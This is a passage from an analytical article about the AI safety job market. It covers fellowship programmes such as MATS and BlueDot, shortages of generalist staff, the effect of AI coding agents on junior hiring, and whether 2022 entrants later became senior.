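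Teichman also found that the labs had two kinds of safety job, which helps explain why their growth did so little for trainees. Some people research new methods, while others build those methods into products without making the model worse at anything else. The labs fill many of the second kind of job with engineers they already employ, so a lab could double that part of its safety work without hiring anyone from a fellowship.

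AI was also making junior jobs scarcer, or at least employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Senior engineers could tell when an AI coding agent had designed something badly and correct it, while junior engineers often accepted the code and someone else had to rewrite it. Google DeepMind now lets candidates use coding agents in all its engineering interviews and expects most who choose not to will fail. That could help a junior applicant who is very good with agents, but it makes the ability to write an experiment by hand worth much less than in 2022.

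Interviewees also expected demand for Connectors to recover. Those at most of the technical organisations thought that people who could create new lines of research would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. That would help the theorists of 2022 who are still in the field and have good ideas. But this is only a forecast, and the interviewees of 2024 had not agreed about what the field would need next. When a reader asked how well the earlier study had held up, Teichman said that MATS had not formally checked.

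### Why posts stayed empty

Some jobs outside research were hard to fill even with hundreds of applicants. The people who counted the fellowships in 2026 also argued, after talking to about 30 senior leaders over six months, that the field's worst shortage was of generalists, such as programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders. In their experience, a research post drew dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist post often drew no more than five who met the basic requirements. They expected only about 300 people to go through fellowships for generalist work that year. They had a reason to stress the shortage, because they were launching a programme to train generalists, but they had also done a lot of hiring.

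Two other investigators conducted a first set of interviews, mostly with organisations that worked on governance or on training newcomers. Employers usually said they had found generalists through personal connections. One small research organisation had solved its hiring problem with a single referral. Several people thought there were enough keen young generalists but too few experienced ones.

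The researchers then spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety after an average of 15 years in fields such as law, government and technology. One had gone through eight hiring stages over eight months, including eight hours of written tests, for a job managing a small team. Most of the 18 had heard about the study through an article on how hard it was to get into the field, so people who had moved easily were probably missing.

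Employers' accounts partly supported the applicants' side. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post, and a hiring manager said that every round produced at least 20 people who looked qualified to go further. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of five or fewer unless employers mean different things by "qualified". Some screened for things that people mostly pick up inside the community, such as having attended its events or knowing its vocabulary. A former civil servant had repeatedly heard that government employees were too rigid for AI safety.

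One employer found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly when they tried out the work. Some employers thought a good senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks. Someone who had run a regional AI safety group was sceptical, because people in the field disagree so deeply about strategy that a short summary of their views is misleading.

Many applicants were either juniors who knew the field but had little experience or experienced professionals who were new to it. Employers wanted people with both field knowledge and experience, preferably people they already knew.

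### Whether the early entrants moved up

A person who trained in 2022 and stayed could fit that description by 2025. If McAleese's totals are right, at least 700 of the 1,100 workers in 2025, or 64%, had arrived since his first count. Someone who had a job in the field by that first count and kept it would be among the longest-serving third. They would also have had three years to work with the people now hiring.

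Some of the early entrants moved up. MATS now lists Hobbhahn as a mentor, for example. Another early fellow told MATS in 2024 that they spent almost all their time on research, building a team and mentoring.

But time in the field does not automatically make someone senior. Many of the early fellows in that survey were working independently. Someone who spends three years working alone on grants may write good papers, but gets no chance to manage a team or learn to work in a large codebase. Organisations can also find senior people elsewhere. The British institute's leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities and the intelligence services. If most senior posts went to people like them, the demand for senior staff did little to help the trainees of 2022 find jobs.

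The growth after 2023 also came too late to explain why many of the early entrants were able to join the field, since BlueDot had already found its 105 newcomers by early 2024. Later hiring may have moved some of them from grants to jobs and brought in others from the same course whom BlueDot had not counted.

MATS could test part of this quite easily by checking how many of its roughly 100 mentors were fellows in its first three rounds.

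For the reading course, someone would need to look up the 342 people on BlueDot's list again and record when each person first got a safety job, whether they had previously lived on grants, and how many people they now manage. Most people become more senior with time, so they should be compared with later entrants at the same stage. People who entered in 2024 will reach three years in the field in 2027. If the 2022 entrants managed more people after three years than the 2024 entrants do then, arriving early probably helped them.

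The people who left matter more for judging the surplus, and a follow-up would need to cover whether they applied for safety jobs again when hiring picked up. Someone who came second for a safety job in 2023 and then went into another industry might by 2025 have been the kind of experienced candidate employers were struggling to find.
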